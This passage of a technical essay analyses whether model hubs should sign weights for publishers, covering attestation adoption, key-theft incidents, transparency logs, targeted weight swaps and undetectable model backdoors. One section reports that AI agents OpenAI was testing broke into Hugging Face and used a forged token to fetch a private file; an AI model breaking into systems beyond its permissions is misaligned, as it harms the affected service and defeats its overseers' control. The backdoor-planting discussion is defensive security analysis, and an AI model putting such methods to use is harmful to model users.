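Most of that rise probably came from the default setting. Attestations depend on trusted publishing, the kind of build-job login that Hugging Face introduced in 2026. According to Trail of Bits, the standard GitHub upload action has created them by default since 29 October 2024. PyPI had received more than 20,000 attestations by 14 November (PyPI, 2024). Some may predate the default, but PGP users had needed more than a year to upload that many signatures. Sigstore also credits the default for the rapid adoption.

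PyPI's figures don't show how many publishers made attestations deliberately, but they do put an upper limit on how well the default works. Trusted publishers accounted for more than 20% of uploads in 2025, so at most about 85% of the uploads that could have carried an attestation did.

Publishers still had to choose trusted publishing and set it up once for each project. PyPI's *Trusted Publishing is popular, now for GitLab Self-Managed and Organizations* (2025) reports that it accounted for about 10% of files in February 2024 and over 25% in October 2025. The growth began before attestations existed, and the obvious attraction was that projects no longer had to store an upload password. Publishers got signatures as a by-product of a feature they wanted for other reasons, much as Android developers accepted Google's signing along with smaller apps.

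npm's provenance statements spread less automatically. Sigstore (2023) dates their public trial from April to September 2023. Publishers had to ask for them with an extra setting, and some prominent projects did. semver, which handles version numbers for much of the JavaScript world, was using them by June 2023. GitHub (2025) announced automatic provenance for trusted publishing in July 2025. The default isn't entirely reliable, since philna.sh (2026) followed npm's instructions and found that provenance did not appear without a further change.

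*A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found provenance on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. All had at least four releases between April 2024 and September 2026, so these figures describe active projects. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026), which counted entire registries, found attestations or similar records on the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages across npm, PyPI and the main registries for Rust and Ruby. Abandoned packages probably explain much of the gap, because nobody will go back and sign them. Nobody would go back and sign the many Hugging Face models that hardly anyone uses, either.

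Projects that attest also seem to be better run. Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild packages from their source code and compare the results with the published files. Even when they located the source without using the attestations, attested packages matched more often than unattested ones, by 16.5 to 39.9 percentage points depending on the registry. Using the attestations added at most 3.6 points. The publishers who have signed so far were therefore probably the easiest to persuade, and a hub shouldn't assume that the rest will sign at the same rate.

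npm's own key, by comparison, signs every release. If the aim is a signature of some kind on every model, hub signing wins easily.

### How many people check

No one seems to have measured how many people verify model signatures. *modelvet* exists partly because Hugging Face's standard download functions can't report whether a file passed the hub's malware scans. The scan results appear on the website, so a script that downloads a model doesn't receive them. *modelvet* also checks for an OMS signature, but users have to find and install it first.

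Package users are in a similar position. When PyPI launched attestations, Trail of Bits said that checking by installation programs was "notably missing" and that this wasn't an acceptable end state. ONNX, which maintains a common file format for models, tells people who want to verify its Python package to install a separate program and give it the expected source repository and the exact file name. Signatures added by registries can also go unchecked. On NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, the repository can countersign packages, but installation programs don't require the countersignature by default, as *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out.

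Checking can also be lenient when it does happen. Red Hat built signature checks into a system that manages AI agents, with a trial mode that records failures without blocking anything. Even after an administrator turns on enforcement, the system accepts agent descriptions that have no signature. This lets teams adopt signing gradually, but an attacker could get past the check by deleting the signature.

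The best data on stricter checking come from pnpm, an alternative program for installing npm packages. Since November 2025 it has had an optional setting that blocks a release if an earlier release of the same package had stronger evidence of where it came from. Santos-Grueiro found the setting in 4,516 public GitHub repositories belonging to 2,645 owners. That is a respectable number for a setting people have to find and turn on, though tiny compared with npm's user base.

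The setting blocked the installation of 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages and 76 of 997 recently updated ones. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of the 16 failures. Its maintainers had fixed a security flaw in a newer version, then published the same fix for an older version by hand, without provenance. pnpm therefore rejected the fix as a possible takeover. Over a third of the repositories that use the setting have added exceptions to it.

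Santos-Grueiro also replayed the rule on 41 malicious releases from 12 attacks with stolen credentials. It caught 17. The other 24 belonged to packages that had never published such evidence, so there was nothing to compare. Waiting a day before installing any new release would have kept out 36 of the 41, because registries usually removed them within hours. Model users could adopt the same delay whether or not anyone signs.

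A check for changes in npm's own signing key would have been useless here. It raised one alert among the 41 releases, and only because npm had replaced its key that year. Publishers' signatures can do more against stolen accounts, but only if they appear on every release, so that users' software can rely on them. A lab that signs most of its releases but forgets the occasional fix will train its users to ignore the warnings. Automatic signing is also valuable because it prevents these omissions.

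### Why the hub's own badge adds little

A hub can verify signatures itself so that users don't have to, and show the result on the model's page, as in Kaggle's prototype. But users learn very little from that result if the hub also made the signature.

Suppose Marlpit's model page shows a "signed" badge. If the hub is honest and secure, the files are the ones it received from Marlpit's account, but a user who downloads them from the hub over an encrypted connection already has that assurance without the signature. If an intruder controls the hub, the intruder can replace the weights and have the hub sign the new ones, or leave the old signature unchanged and display the badge anyway. The user sees the same page whether or not the hub is compromised.

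A participant in an older mailing-list discussion, *GnuPG signatures on PyPI*, argued that if PyPI required everyone to sign packages, people would be tempted to fetch each signing key from the PyPI account that uploaded the package. They would then have "the exact same guarantee" that the encrypted connection to PyPI already gave them, plus a lot of complicated software.

If the hub keeps its signing system well apart from its file storage, an intruder who reaches only the storage can't sign the altered weights, and the badge should disappear when the hub next checks. A visible mark may also encourage publishers to sign, as Docker Hub's 2019 changes perhaps did, but only if publishers have to do something to earn it. A badge that every upload receives automatically gives them no reason to add their own signature.

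Users may also read too much into such a mark. Woodruff, who helped design PyPI's attestations, warns that trusted publishing "is not, and cannot be, a signal for package trust or quality", and says PyPI deliberately frustrates attempts to use it as one.

### Default signing without the hub's key

OpenSSF's case study treats automatic signing as a reason for hubs to become login providers. PyPI shows that they don't have to. A hub could copy its method for models:

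1. Marlpit registers its GitHub build job with the hub once, as Hugging Face already allows.
2. When the job publishes a model, the hub's upload action asks GitHub for two identity tokens. One is addressed to the hub and permits the upload. The other is addressed to Sigstore.
3. The action signs the manifest through Sigstore on the build machine.
4. It uploads the model with its signature. The hub checks the signature and rejects the upload if the check fails.

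Marlpit has nothing to do after step 1. The hub supplies the software and sets the default, but it never receives the signing key. It also can't use its own token to get a certificate in Marlpit's name, because Fulcio accepts only tokens addressed to Sigstore. The hub could still put malicious code in the upload action, but that code would run on other people's machines, where they could inspect it or stay on an older version. A hub that held the keys could misuse them without anyone outside seeing it.

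OpenSSF (2025) already offers the signing software both as a command and as a library for build systems and automated publishing. Running it in a build job may also avoid the kind of dependency conflict that made Kaggle retreat, since a build job, unlike most researchers' laptops, can start from a clean, known set of software.

However, many model publishers train on a rented cluster and upload from a script or notebook rather than a build job. Nobody has reported how many Hugging Face uploads come from build jobs, and the share could easily be lower than PyPI's 20%. Schorlemmer and colleagues also note that many people on Hugging Face are researchers with little incentive to follow security practices.

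For these people, the upload program could open a browser window, ask them to log in to Google or GitHub, and then sign on their own computer. This adds one login to each release, which a small lab can manage but some people will skip. Clusters without a browser need a different arrangement, such as an identity that the company issues to its training jobs. The hub can avoid both problems by vouching for the uploader itself, as Kaggle did. Only in this case does automatic signing require giving the hub the power to sign in the publisher's name.

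A hub can also increase signing by requiring it. Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend this for registries in general, and note that none of them had yet combined a requirement with a dedicated tool. Requiring signatures from every hobbyist would be excessive. A hub could reasonably start with the organisations whose models get the most downloads, because they have the staff to set up a build job and their signatures would reach the most users.

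## What an intruder gains from a hub that can sign

If a hub can sign for publishers, anyone who takes over its signing system can too. How much an intruder gains depends on which part of the hub they reach and on who else has to sign. The table below compares five signing arrangements under five failures. It assumes that users' software checks signatures and already knows which signer to expect. It shows whose models an intruder could replace without the signature check failing, except in the case of a lost key, where it shows the remedy.

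| Arrangement | Stolen upload account | Altered storage | Takeover of the hub's signing service or identity key | Stolen publisher key | Lost publisher key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A key that the hub owns | Marlpit's | Nobody's | Everyone's | No such key | No such key |
| A key that the hub keeps for each publisher | Marlpit's | Nobody's | Everyone's | Marlpit's | The hub makes a new one |
| The hub vouches for the uploader's identity | Marlpit's | Nobody's | Everyone's | Almost nothing to steal | Nothing to lose |
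| The publisher's own key or identity | Nobody's | Nobody's | Nobody's | Marlpit's, if the thief can deliver the files | Marlpit announces a new signer |
| Publisher signature plus countersignature, both required | Nobody's | Nobody's | Nobody's | Marlpit's, if the thief also has its upload account | Marlpit announces a new signer and the hub can confirm it |

A stolen upload account defeats every kind of hub signing, because the hub can't tell the thief from Marlpit. The last two rows assume that Marlpit keeps its signing access separate from its upload access.

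Signatures work best against an intruder who can alter the stored model files but cannot reach the system that signs them. But if a hub stores uploads during the day and signs them overnight, the intruder has several hours to change files before then. The intruder could also restore a withdrawn version whose signature is still valid, unless users' software requires a countersignature that names the version.

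An intruder who takes over the hub's own key can falsely certify only that files came from the hub. This is less deceptive than forging Marlpit's signature, but it does as much damage if users' software accepts anything the hub has signed.

When the hub vouches for identities, each key lasts only a few minutes, so a thief would go after Marlpit's account instead. When the hub keeps a key for each publisher, Marlpit may keep a copy too, as Google allows Android developers to do, and a thief could steal either one. A thief who steals a key that only Marlpit holds still has to get the altered weights to users, through the hub or another website.

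### Red Hat and Fedora in 2008

Red Hat sells a version of the Linux operating system and signs its packages with company keys. On 22 August 2008 it announced that it had detected an intrusion the week before. Red Hat's *RHSA-2008:0855* (2008) reports that the intruder signed a small number of OpenSSH packages for versions 4 and 5 of Red Hat Enterprise Linux. Administrators use OpenSSH to log in to servers remotely. Tenable's *CVE-2008-3844*, an entry in a public catalogue of security flaws, describes the packages as containing a Trojan horse and carrying a legitimate Red Hat signature.

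Red Hat didn't explain in its notices how its staff found the intruder or how long the intruder had been inside. It was "highly confident" that the intruder had not reached Red Hat Network, the service that delivers updates to its customers. If so, only people who got Red Hat packages elsewhere were at risk, and as of 27 August nobody knew of any site offering the altered ones. The intruder could sign packages but apparently had no way to deliver them. A model hub usually does both jobs, so it would get the same protection only if it kept its signing and delivery systems well apart.

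The altered packages would still pass a signature check, so Red Hat's *OpenSSH blacklist script* (2008) gave users a small program that searched their machines for the bad signatures. A hub could publish a similar list of bad root hashes, and the list would work better if download programs checked it automatically.

Fedora, a free version of Linux that Red Hat sponsors, had an intrusion in the same month. According to *Update and Report on Fedora August 2008 Intrusion* (Frields, 2009), the intruder used an administrator's stolen login key to enter a system where Fedora signed packages, then installed altered versions of OpenSSH and the packaging program. These altered versions could have captured the signing key's passphrase the next time someone signed a package.

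Nobody signed anything while the altered packaging program was installed. The last signing session had ended at 01:00 on 12 August, and the intruder installed the program at 22:31 that night. Twenty minutes later a routine scheduled job failed and sent the administrators an error message. When they investigated, they noticed that the software on the machine had changed. Fedora concluded that the intruder had never obtained the passphrase, but that outcome was partly luck.

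### Replacing a shared key

Fedora replaced its signing key anyway, as a precaution. According to Fedora's *New Signing Key*, the project had to sign the existing packages again, move them to a new repository, announce the change, and then remove the old key from users' machines. Frields (2008), in *Fedora intrusion update, 2008-09-19 UTC 0230*, announced that updates were available again, more than five weeks after the intrusion.

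Re-signing would be easier for a model hub in one respect, because it could issue new OMS signatures without changing the model files. But it would first have to check that the weights in its storage were the right ones. Fedora spent about three days comparing its build system with known source code. A hub can't recompute a model from source code, so it would need a list of hashes that the intruder couldn't have changed. Publishers' own signatures would supply one. For models whose publishers never signed, the hub would have to rely on backups or ask each publisher to compare the files with its own copy.

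### Microsoft's identity key

The theft that most resembles an attack on a hub's identity system was discovered in 2023. Microsoft's login system gives each user a token, which the company signs so that its other services will accept it. Hackers whom US officials and Microsoft link to China obtained one of the signing keys and used it to make their own tokens. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, found that the hackers had read email at 22 organisations and in 503 related personal accounts. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

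Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. The company replaced these keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped after the process contributed to a major outage. It had no alarm to warn staff that a key was getting old. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Microsoft's mail service checked tokens made it work for business and government accounts too.

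The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the break-in. On 15 June 2023 the department's security staff saw unusual access to mailboxes in a log that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence. The hackers had been reading some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over devices, and took until 26 June to discover that they were making forged tokens, which are hard to spot because their signatures are real.

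Microsoft still doesn't know how the hackers got the key. In *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), it originally blamed a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program crashes. In March 2024 the company added a correction that it had found no crash dump containing the key. Its leading hypothesis is still that the key left the secure environment by mistake and the hackers reached it through an engineer's account. They controlled such an account between April and August 2021, so they may have held the key for nearly two years before anyone caught them.

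A hub that acts as a login provider, as in Kaggle's prototype, needs this kind of key. An intruder who had it could sign altered weights as Marlpit or any other publisher on the hub, without stealing any passwords.

A lab that signs through Sigstore with a Microsoft account depends on Microsoft's identity keys in the same way, but someone who stole one of those keys would still need a way to put an altered model on the hub.

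### Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and reached production signing material. An agent used a forged token to fetch a private file. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* describes this as a key for signing identity tokens, so it was not a model-signing key. Hugging Face documents no service that signs models for publishers, so the incident can't show how well a hub would protect a model-signing key. But it does show that intruders can reach some signing keys at the largest hub, which makes the 1% yearly risk in the example below hard to dismiss as alarmist.

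Users mostly have to rely on Hugging Face's statement that nobody changed the public models. If the publisher signed a model, users can check it themselves. For example, someone who downloaded an IBM Granite model that month can verify IBM's signature, which nobody could have forged with Hugging Face's keys.

### Ten publishers a year or a thousand at once

Suppose a thousand publishers each hold their own key, and each has a 1% chance of losing control of it in any year. On average, thieves get ten keys a year. If one hub instead signs for all thousand publishers and has the same 1% chance of losing control of its signing system, the average is still ten publishers affected a year, but in a year when the hub does lose control, an intruder can sign for all thousand.

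| Arrangement | Average publishers affected per year | Usual year | One-in-a-hundred year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 publishers with a 1% risk each | 10 | 4 to 16 | About 18 |
| One hub with a 1% risk | 10 | None | 1,000 |
| One hub with a 0.1% risk | 1 | None | None |

The hub with a 0.1% risk would also have a year with 1,000 victims, but on average only once in a thousand years. If the keys were separate and failed independently, a year with 20 or more thefts would occur about once in three centuries.

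It would be hard to tell from experience how safe a hub was. A decade without an incident would be weak evidence that a hub's yearly risk was 0.1% rather than 1%, because a hub has a 99% chance of such a decade at the lower risk and a 90% chance at the higher one.

The averages scale harm in proportion to the number of publishers hit, but hitting a thousand at once could easily be more than a hundred times as bad as hitting ten. Every company that used the hub would have to check its models in the same week, and few could switch to an unaffected publisher. On the other hand, a large break-in attracts investigators, while a five-person lab might never notice that its key was stolen.

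Suppose being hit in a mass break-in is *k* times as bad for a publisher as being hit alone. Let *h* be the yearly risk that an intruder takes over the hub's signing system, and *p* the yearly risk that a thief gets a publisher's own signing key. Hub signing would then be better when *k* × *h* is less than *p*. If *h* is 0.1% and *p* is 1%, hub signing is better as long as *k* is below ten.

That comparison is too kind to the hub, because hub signing doesn't protect against stolen upload accounts. If *a* is the yearly risk of such a theft, hub signing is better only when:

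*a* + *k* × *h* < *p*

Here are some results for a publisher risk of 1%:

| Stolen upload account (*a*) | Hub takeover (*h*) | *k* | *a* + *k* × *h* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 1 | 0.3% | Hub signing |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 5 | 0.7% | Hub signing |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 10 | 1.2% | Publisher signing |
| 1% | 0.1% | 1 | 1.1% | Publisher signing |

The hub's better security outweighs the danger of a mass break-in when publishers guard their signing keys much worse than their hub accounts. That may be true of a lab that leaves a long-lived key in a file on a laptop. It is much less likely with Sigstore, where the thief has to break into an account whether the hub or the publisher signs. If the signing account is as well protected as the upload account, *p* is no larger than *a*, and signing by even a perfectly secure hub wouldn't be safer. The formula also slightly overstates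 the risk of publisher signing, since someone who steals Marlpit's signing account may not be able to upload anything.

Real publishers don't fail independently, which counts against publisher signing. Many labs could run the same upload tool in their signing jobs, and a malicious version of it might expose all of them at once, as the altered axios library exposed OpenAI's job. Publishers also differ in importance. Qwen had nearly half the language model downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked, so the theft of its key would be enough to cause a terrible year.

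The hub's risk also grows with the number of publishers it signs for, because a key that can sign for a thousand publishers is worth far more effort to steal than Marlpit's. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that industry researchers link the hackers in the Microsoft case to a 2011 theft of secret keys used to generate login codes for tens of millions of people. Few groups like that would bother with a five-person lab, but they might well spend years on a hub. A hub's security team would have to be good enough to make up for both the stronger attackers and the larger number of victims.

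### Keys that intruders can't copy

A hub can keep its signing keys in a hardware security module, a device that makes signatures but doesn't release the key. Cox (2007), in *New Red Hat Signing Keys*, explains why Red Hat adopted one. The company's older key was a passphrase-protected file on a hard disk. Any authorised employee could have copied it, and perhaps an intruder who captured the passphrase could have too. With the module, employees could request signatures but never see the key, and Red Hat could withdraw a person's access when they changed jobs.

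The new key was for Enterprise Linux 5 and later products, and nineteen months later the intruder signed packages for Enterprise Linux 5. The hardware evidently didn't stop someone with enough access from requesting a signature, but it should have prevented further signing after Red Hat shut the intruder out. When someone claimed on a mailing list that Red Hat's key had been compromised, Rahul replied that he had seen no evidence of this and pointed to the different setup that Cox had described.

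Fedora replaced its key within weeks, but Red Hat was still using the same key for Enterprise Linux 5 in 2010. Hardware storage can't fully explain why Red Hat kept that key, because it also kept the key for Enterprise Linux 4, which was still a file on a disk in 2007.

A key that nobody can copy is also easier to lose. *Why Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 has a new package signing key* (Cox, 2010) describes how Red Hat prepared for this. The company created a spare key on a new computer with no connection to other machines, printed the key and its passphrase, stored the printouts separately, and destroyed the electronic copies. If the hardware failed, somebody could type in the spare key and continue signing updates. A hub with a thousand publishers' keys would probably need encrypted backups instead, and would have to guard those too.

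Microsoft has made similar changes since the 2023 theft. *Securing our future* (2025) reports that Microsoft moved its login signing keys into hardware-based modules and now replaces them automatically. The company also moved the signing service for consumer accounts to confidential virtual machines, which shield a program's memory from the rest of the computer. By November 2025, about 95% of the machines that sign logins for businesses had moved to them too. These are sensible repairs, but Microsoft can say only that they address the methods it suspects the hackers used.

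### A separate key for each publisher

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies use separate keys for separate customers where they can, so that one stolen key doesn't expose them all. Oracle's cloud service already requires each customer to have its own key pair. If a hub did this, a leak of Marlpit's key would expose only Marlpit, and the hub would have to replace only the signatures on Marlpit's models.

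Separate keys don't help much if one signing service can use all of them. An intruder who takes over that service can request signatures with Marlpit's key and every other publisher's. To limit the damage, the hub would have to divide the service, perhaps giving each group of publishers its own machines and staff. It could also limit how many signatures the service makes in an hour. Most publishers release models rarely, so a low limit would inconvenience few of them, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who is after one popular model and needs only one signature.

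The Board also recommends replacing keys often, for example every month. This works well for login tokens, which don't need to last long. But people may want to verify a model's signature years later, so their software has to keep accepting old keys for old signatures. A thief with last year's key could sign altered weights today and backdate the signature by a year. Monthly replacement therefore helps only if each signature has a timestamp from a source other than the hub, such as Sigstore's log.

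### Signing only with the publisher's approval

A hub could also refuse to sign any release until the publisher approves it. Marlpit would upload version 1.3, and one of its employees would confirm the release with a fingerprint or a small security device before the hub signed it.

If the hub's ordinary software checks for this approval, an intruder who takes over that software can skip the check. The hardware module therefore has to check for the approval itself, and refuse to sign without proof from a device that Marlpit holds. Marlpit's employee also has to know what they are approving. An intruder could show them the correct hash on the hub's website while asking their device to approve a different one, so a program on Marlpit's own computer should calculate the root hash and send it to the device.

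That computer also has to be uncompromised. Fedora protected its key with a passphrase that a person had to enter, but the intruder had altered software so that it would capture the passphrase when someone entered it. A device that approves one hash at a time is safer than a passphrase because a stolen approval works only for that release.

By this point Marlpit's device is signing the root hash of Marlpit's manifest with a key that the hub doesn't have, which amounts to publisher signing. The hub could pass Marlpit's approval on to users as the publisher's signature and add its own countersignature. If it didn't pass the approval on, users would have to trust the hub that Marlpit had approved the manifest.

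After the 2008 intrusions, a participant on a Fedora mailing list proposed that installation software require several valid signatures on each package. The signers would build the package on separate systems and compare the results before signing, so that an intruder in one system couldn't get a bad package accepted. Bartlett (2008), in *Time to resurrect multi-key signatures in RPM?*, expected the comparison to be the hardest part, because builds often include the time and the name of the machine. Marlpit and the hub wouldn't have that problem with original weights, because neither would have to rebuild the model.

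## Whether a hub could swap weights without being noticed

Hardware modules and separate signing systems can keep out intruders, but they do little against a hub that decides to change a model. The hub's managers can tell one team to replace Marlpit's weights and another to sign the new ones. A government could order them to do the same and forbid them to tell Marlpit. A rule that two people must approve every signature might stop an employee acting alone.

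Whoever is behind the swap, the substituted files verify if the hub can make the signature that users' software checks for.

| Arrangement | Do the substituted files verify? | Public trace of the new signature |
|---|---|---|
| A key that the hub owns | Yes | None, unless users' software requires a log entry |
| A key that the hub keeps for each publisher | Yes | None, unless users' software requires a log entry |
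| The hub vouches for the uploader's identity through Sigstore | Yes | A log entry in the publisher's name |
| The publisher's own key or identity | No | The hub can't make one |
| Publisher signature plus countersignature, both required | No | The hub can make only its own half |

A hub that can't sign as Marlpit can still serve an old signed version, or alter the files and remove their signature. A log doesn't help against either, because neither requires a forged signature.

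### A swap for everyone or for one customer

A hub can often tell who is downloading a model. According to NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide*, guests can download most of the catalog without signing in, but some models require the user's API key, a secret code that identifies the account. This is an ordinary way to control access, but it would also let a catalog send altered weights to one bank and the original weights to everyone else, much as Murphy feared Google could do with a messaging app.

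Marlpit probably wouldn't find such a swap by downloading its own model, because the hub would send it the original. Only the bank has the altered files, so only it can discover the swap.

A hub is much more likely to be caught if it serves altered weights to everyone than if it serves them to one person. If 10,000 people download the altered weights and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of comparing them with Marlpit's own hashes, about ten people will notice the swap. The chance that nobody does is roughly 1 in 22,000. If only one of these people gets the altered weights, the chance that nobody notices is 99.9%. The hub could reduce its risk further by choosing a customer who never checks.

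A company worried about this could download the model a second time through an account that doesn't carry its name and compare the root hashes. Two companies could also compare their root hashes. Either method can reveal a targeted swap even if nobody involved knows the correct hash.

### What a transparency log adds

A hub that acts as a login provider, as Kaggle did in its prototype, could issue itself an identity token for Marlpit's account. It could then use the token to get a certificate from Fulcio and sign a manifest of altered weights. Sigstore requires Fulcio to publish every certificate in a public log and verification programs to reject any certificate that isn't there. The signature also needs an entry in Rekor, and the model-signing library automatically checks the proof of that entry.

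The hub can therefore send the altered weights to one customer privately, but it has to record the signature in a public log, where Marlpit can find the extra entry in its name. Sigstore promotes the log as protection against a rogue insider who releases models in a company's name, and the log protects against a hub in the same way.

Even when the log works, an entry doesn't include the altered weights or the name of the customer who received them, so Marlpit would have to warn all its users. Some of them might already have run the model.

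Somebody also has to monitor the log. Fulcio doesn't, and Sigstore makes account owners responsible for spotting certificates they didn't request. *model-signing 1.1.1* likewise advises publishers to watch for their own identity, and mentions a monitoring program that Sigstore was developing to run on GitHub. Marlpit's five employees would have to set up a monitor, keep a list of their real releases, and investigate any entry that wasn't on it. Labs that let a hub sign to avoid the work seem unlikely to take this on. An organisation independent of the hub could monitor the log for them and email them about each new entry.

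A swap is harder for a publisher to notice if the hub signs with its own key. Even if the hub logged every signature, the entries would carry the hub's identity, so the publisher would have to find its own models among everyone else's. The hub could help by recording the model's name in each entry, but a dishonest hub could record the wrong one.

Users' software also has to require the log entry. Red Hat explains that an OMS signature file made with a bare key or an ordinary certificate contains no log entry. A hub could offer one of these instead of a Sigstore signature, and software that accepted any valid OMS signature would not check for an entry.

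Finally, everyone has to see the same log. Rekor's operators could in theory show the bank a log with the forged entry and show Marlpit one without it. Rekor regularly signs a hash of the whole log, so people who compare these hashes can detect two conflicting versions. The hub doesn't run Rekor, so it would need the operators' help to present two versions, or a government would have to order both to cooperate.

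A log doesn't control which files a hub sends, so Google goes too far when it writes that with public signatures "split-view attacks are not possible" and every user gets exactly the same model. A hub that can sign as Marlpit could log two manifests for the same version and give one customer a different manifest from everyone else, and both would verify. The swap could be discovered from the log, which should deter a hub that cares about its reputation, but may not deter a government that needs secrecy for only a few days.

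### NVIDIA's signatures and the public log

NVIDIA's signatures on its catalog models are almost certainly not in a public log, though NVIDIA doesn't say so outright. Its instructions for checking a model don't involve a log. For its software containers, it tells users of recent versions of the verification program to add an option that skips the log check. VMware gives the same option for its own catalog and explains that it doesn't upload its signatures to any public log, but NVIDIA gives no such explanation.

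Whether NVIDIA logs every model signature makes little difference to users, because the recommended check would accept a signature that has no log entry. NVIDIA could therefore sign a second version of a model for one customer and leave no public trace. There is no evidence that it has done so.

NVIDIA wouldn't have to give up its long-lived key to fix this. NVIDIA's *Artifact Verification* covers aicr, a tool that produces deployment bundles. Users can sign these bundles with a long-lived key, and aicr still checks for a Rekor entry by default. The bundle includes proof of the entry, so a computer that has already stored Sigstore's trusted keys can check it offline. NVIDIA could do the same for its model catalog. Customers, or a researcher acting for them, could then look for models with more signatures than released versions.

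### Why altered weights are hard to spot

With open-source software, a suspicious user can read the source code, or rebuild the program and compare the result with the published version. Neither check works well for weights. Google calls a model an "uninspectable collection of weights", and anyone who opens one of Marlpit's weight files will find a long list of numbers with no indication of what each one does. Someone who has both the original and the altered file can see which numbers changed, but usually can't tell what the change does.

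Training the model again seldom produces the same bytes. Computers round the result of each addition, so a total can differ slightly when parallel processors add the same numbers in a different order. These differences can grow over a long training run. Careful engineers can remove much of the variation, but an outsider would also need Marlpit's data, its exact software and settings, and a large computing budget.

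Users can test how a model behaves, but a backdoor may affect only inputs that no tester would think to try. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors can't be detected by any practical method if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The paper studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants for small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

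More precisely, the dishonest trainer produces a classifier *h* and a secret backdoor key. For any input *x*, someone with the key can quickly compute a very similar input *x*′ that gets the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can distinguish *h* from an honestly trained classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues describe two ways to do this:

| | Hidden signature check | Rigged random numbers |
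|---|---|---|
| Models it works on | Any classifier | Two kinds of network with a single hidden layer |
| What an inspector may do | Query the model | Read all the weights and the training data |
| What has to be true | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, infeasible to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard for one kind of network, and finding a faint pattern in noisy data is hard for the other |
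| What someone learns from seeing a triggered input | Not enough to make another | Enough to trigger the backdoor on any input |

A hub could add the signature-check backdoor to a finished model without having the training data. The altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid digital signature, and if it is, the added code chooses the answer. Without the secret key, nobody can find an input that triggers the backdoor, even with all the weights. But an inspector might notice the added code, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to hide.

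The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training, which leaves nothing to notice. A hub couldn't do this to weights that Marlpit had already trained, so it would have to train a replacement. The proof also covers only networks far simpler than a language model. Goldwasser and colleagues speculate that the method would work on other kinds, but they don't prove it.

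Further training might not remove a backdoor either. The same paper shows how to rewrite any network so that it gives the same answers but ordinary training no longer changes it. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

Defenders have a better chance of detecting the backdoor if the hub plants it by training a language model on poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that attackers can't give a backdoor this kind of cryptographic protection if the model learns the trigger only from the examples' labels. Any procedure that can teach a model to recognise the trigger can also teach a defender to do so, using no more examples than the attacker did. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters supported this result.

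This gives Marlpit's users limited reassurance, because the defender needs labelled examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and a user who doesn't suspect an attack is unlikely to have them. Kaneko's result also doesn't apply if the hub edits the weights directly.

### Checking against Marlpit's own manifest

None of these methods hides a swap from someone who has the right hashes, because changing even one weight changes the hash. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an inspector can't tell a backdoored model from an honestly trained one, but Marlpit's users only need to know whether their files are the ones Marlpit released.

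Marlpit and a user could make the comparison like this:

1. Before uploading version 1.2, Marlpit hashes the files on its own computers. It shouldn't download them from the hub to do this, because the hub might already have changed them.
2. Marlpit posts the manifest on its own website, and perhaps also on a code-hosting service that another company runs. The list of hashes in Google's code transparency travels inside the app, where Google could delete it, but the hub can't touch this manifest.
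3. The user downloads the model and hashes the files with a program that didn't come from the hub.
4. The user compares the results with Marlpit's manifest before loading the model.

If the hub had replaced the second weight file and signed a new manifest, the user would find:

| File | Marlpit's website | Manifest signed by the hub | User's disk |
|---|---|---|---|
| config.json | 5d1e…a07c | 5d1e…a07c | 5d1e…a07c |
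| weights-1-of-3.safetensors | 91b4…3fe2 | 91b4…3fe2 | 91b4…3fe2 |
| weights-2-of-3.safetensors | c860…17d9 | 4b07…c2e1 | 4b07…c2e1 |
| weights-3-of-3.safetensors | 2fa7…e45b | 2fa7…e45b | 2fa7…e45b |

The signature check succeeds because the hub signed the altered file, and only the comparison with Marlpit's website reveals the swap. The user should keep the files and the signature, which together are good evidence that the hub, or someone able to use its signing system, signed weights that Marlpit never released.

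Marlpit doesn't need a signing key for any of this. But the user has to look up a new manifest for every version, and whoever hosts Marlpit's website could show one visitor a false manifest. If Marlpit signs the manifest, the user only has to find out once which signer to expect, and software can check the signature on each version.

Someone who uses a model on the hub's own servers never receives the weights, so they can't hash them to check for a swap. Sharif's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, lists companies quietly substituting weaker models as one threat to users. Under the proposal, servers would sign each answer together with details of the model that produced it. This would leave a record for later disputes, but a dishonest server could sign false details.

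### Converted and quantized copies

Marlpit's hashes also stop matching when a hub changes the files for a good reason. For example, CoSAI expects that a hub might convert a model to a new format and redistribute it.

A new format may leave every weight the same. If the hub splits Marlpit's three weight files into six, the file hashes change, but a user with both versions can load them and compare the numbers. Marlpit could save users the second download by publishing a hash of each block of weights as well as each file. The block hashes would stay the same after the conversion if everyone computed them from the same number format and in the same order.

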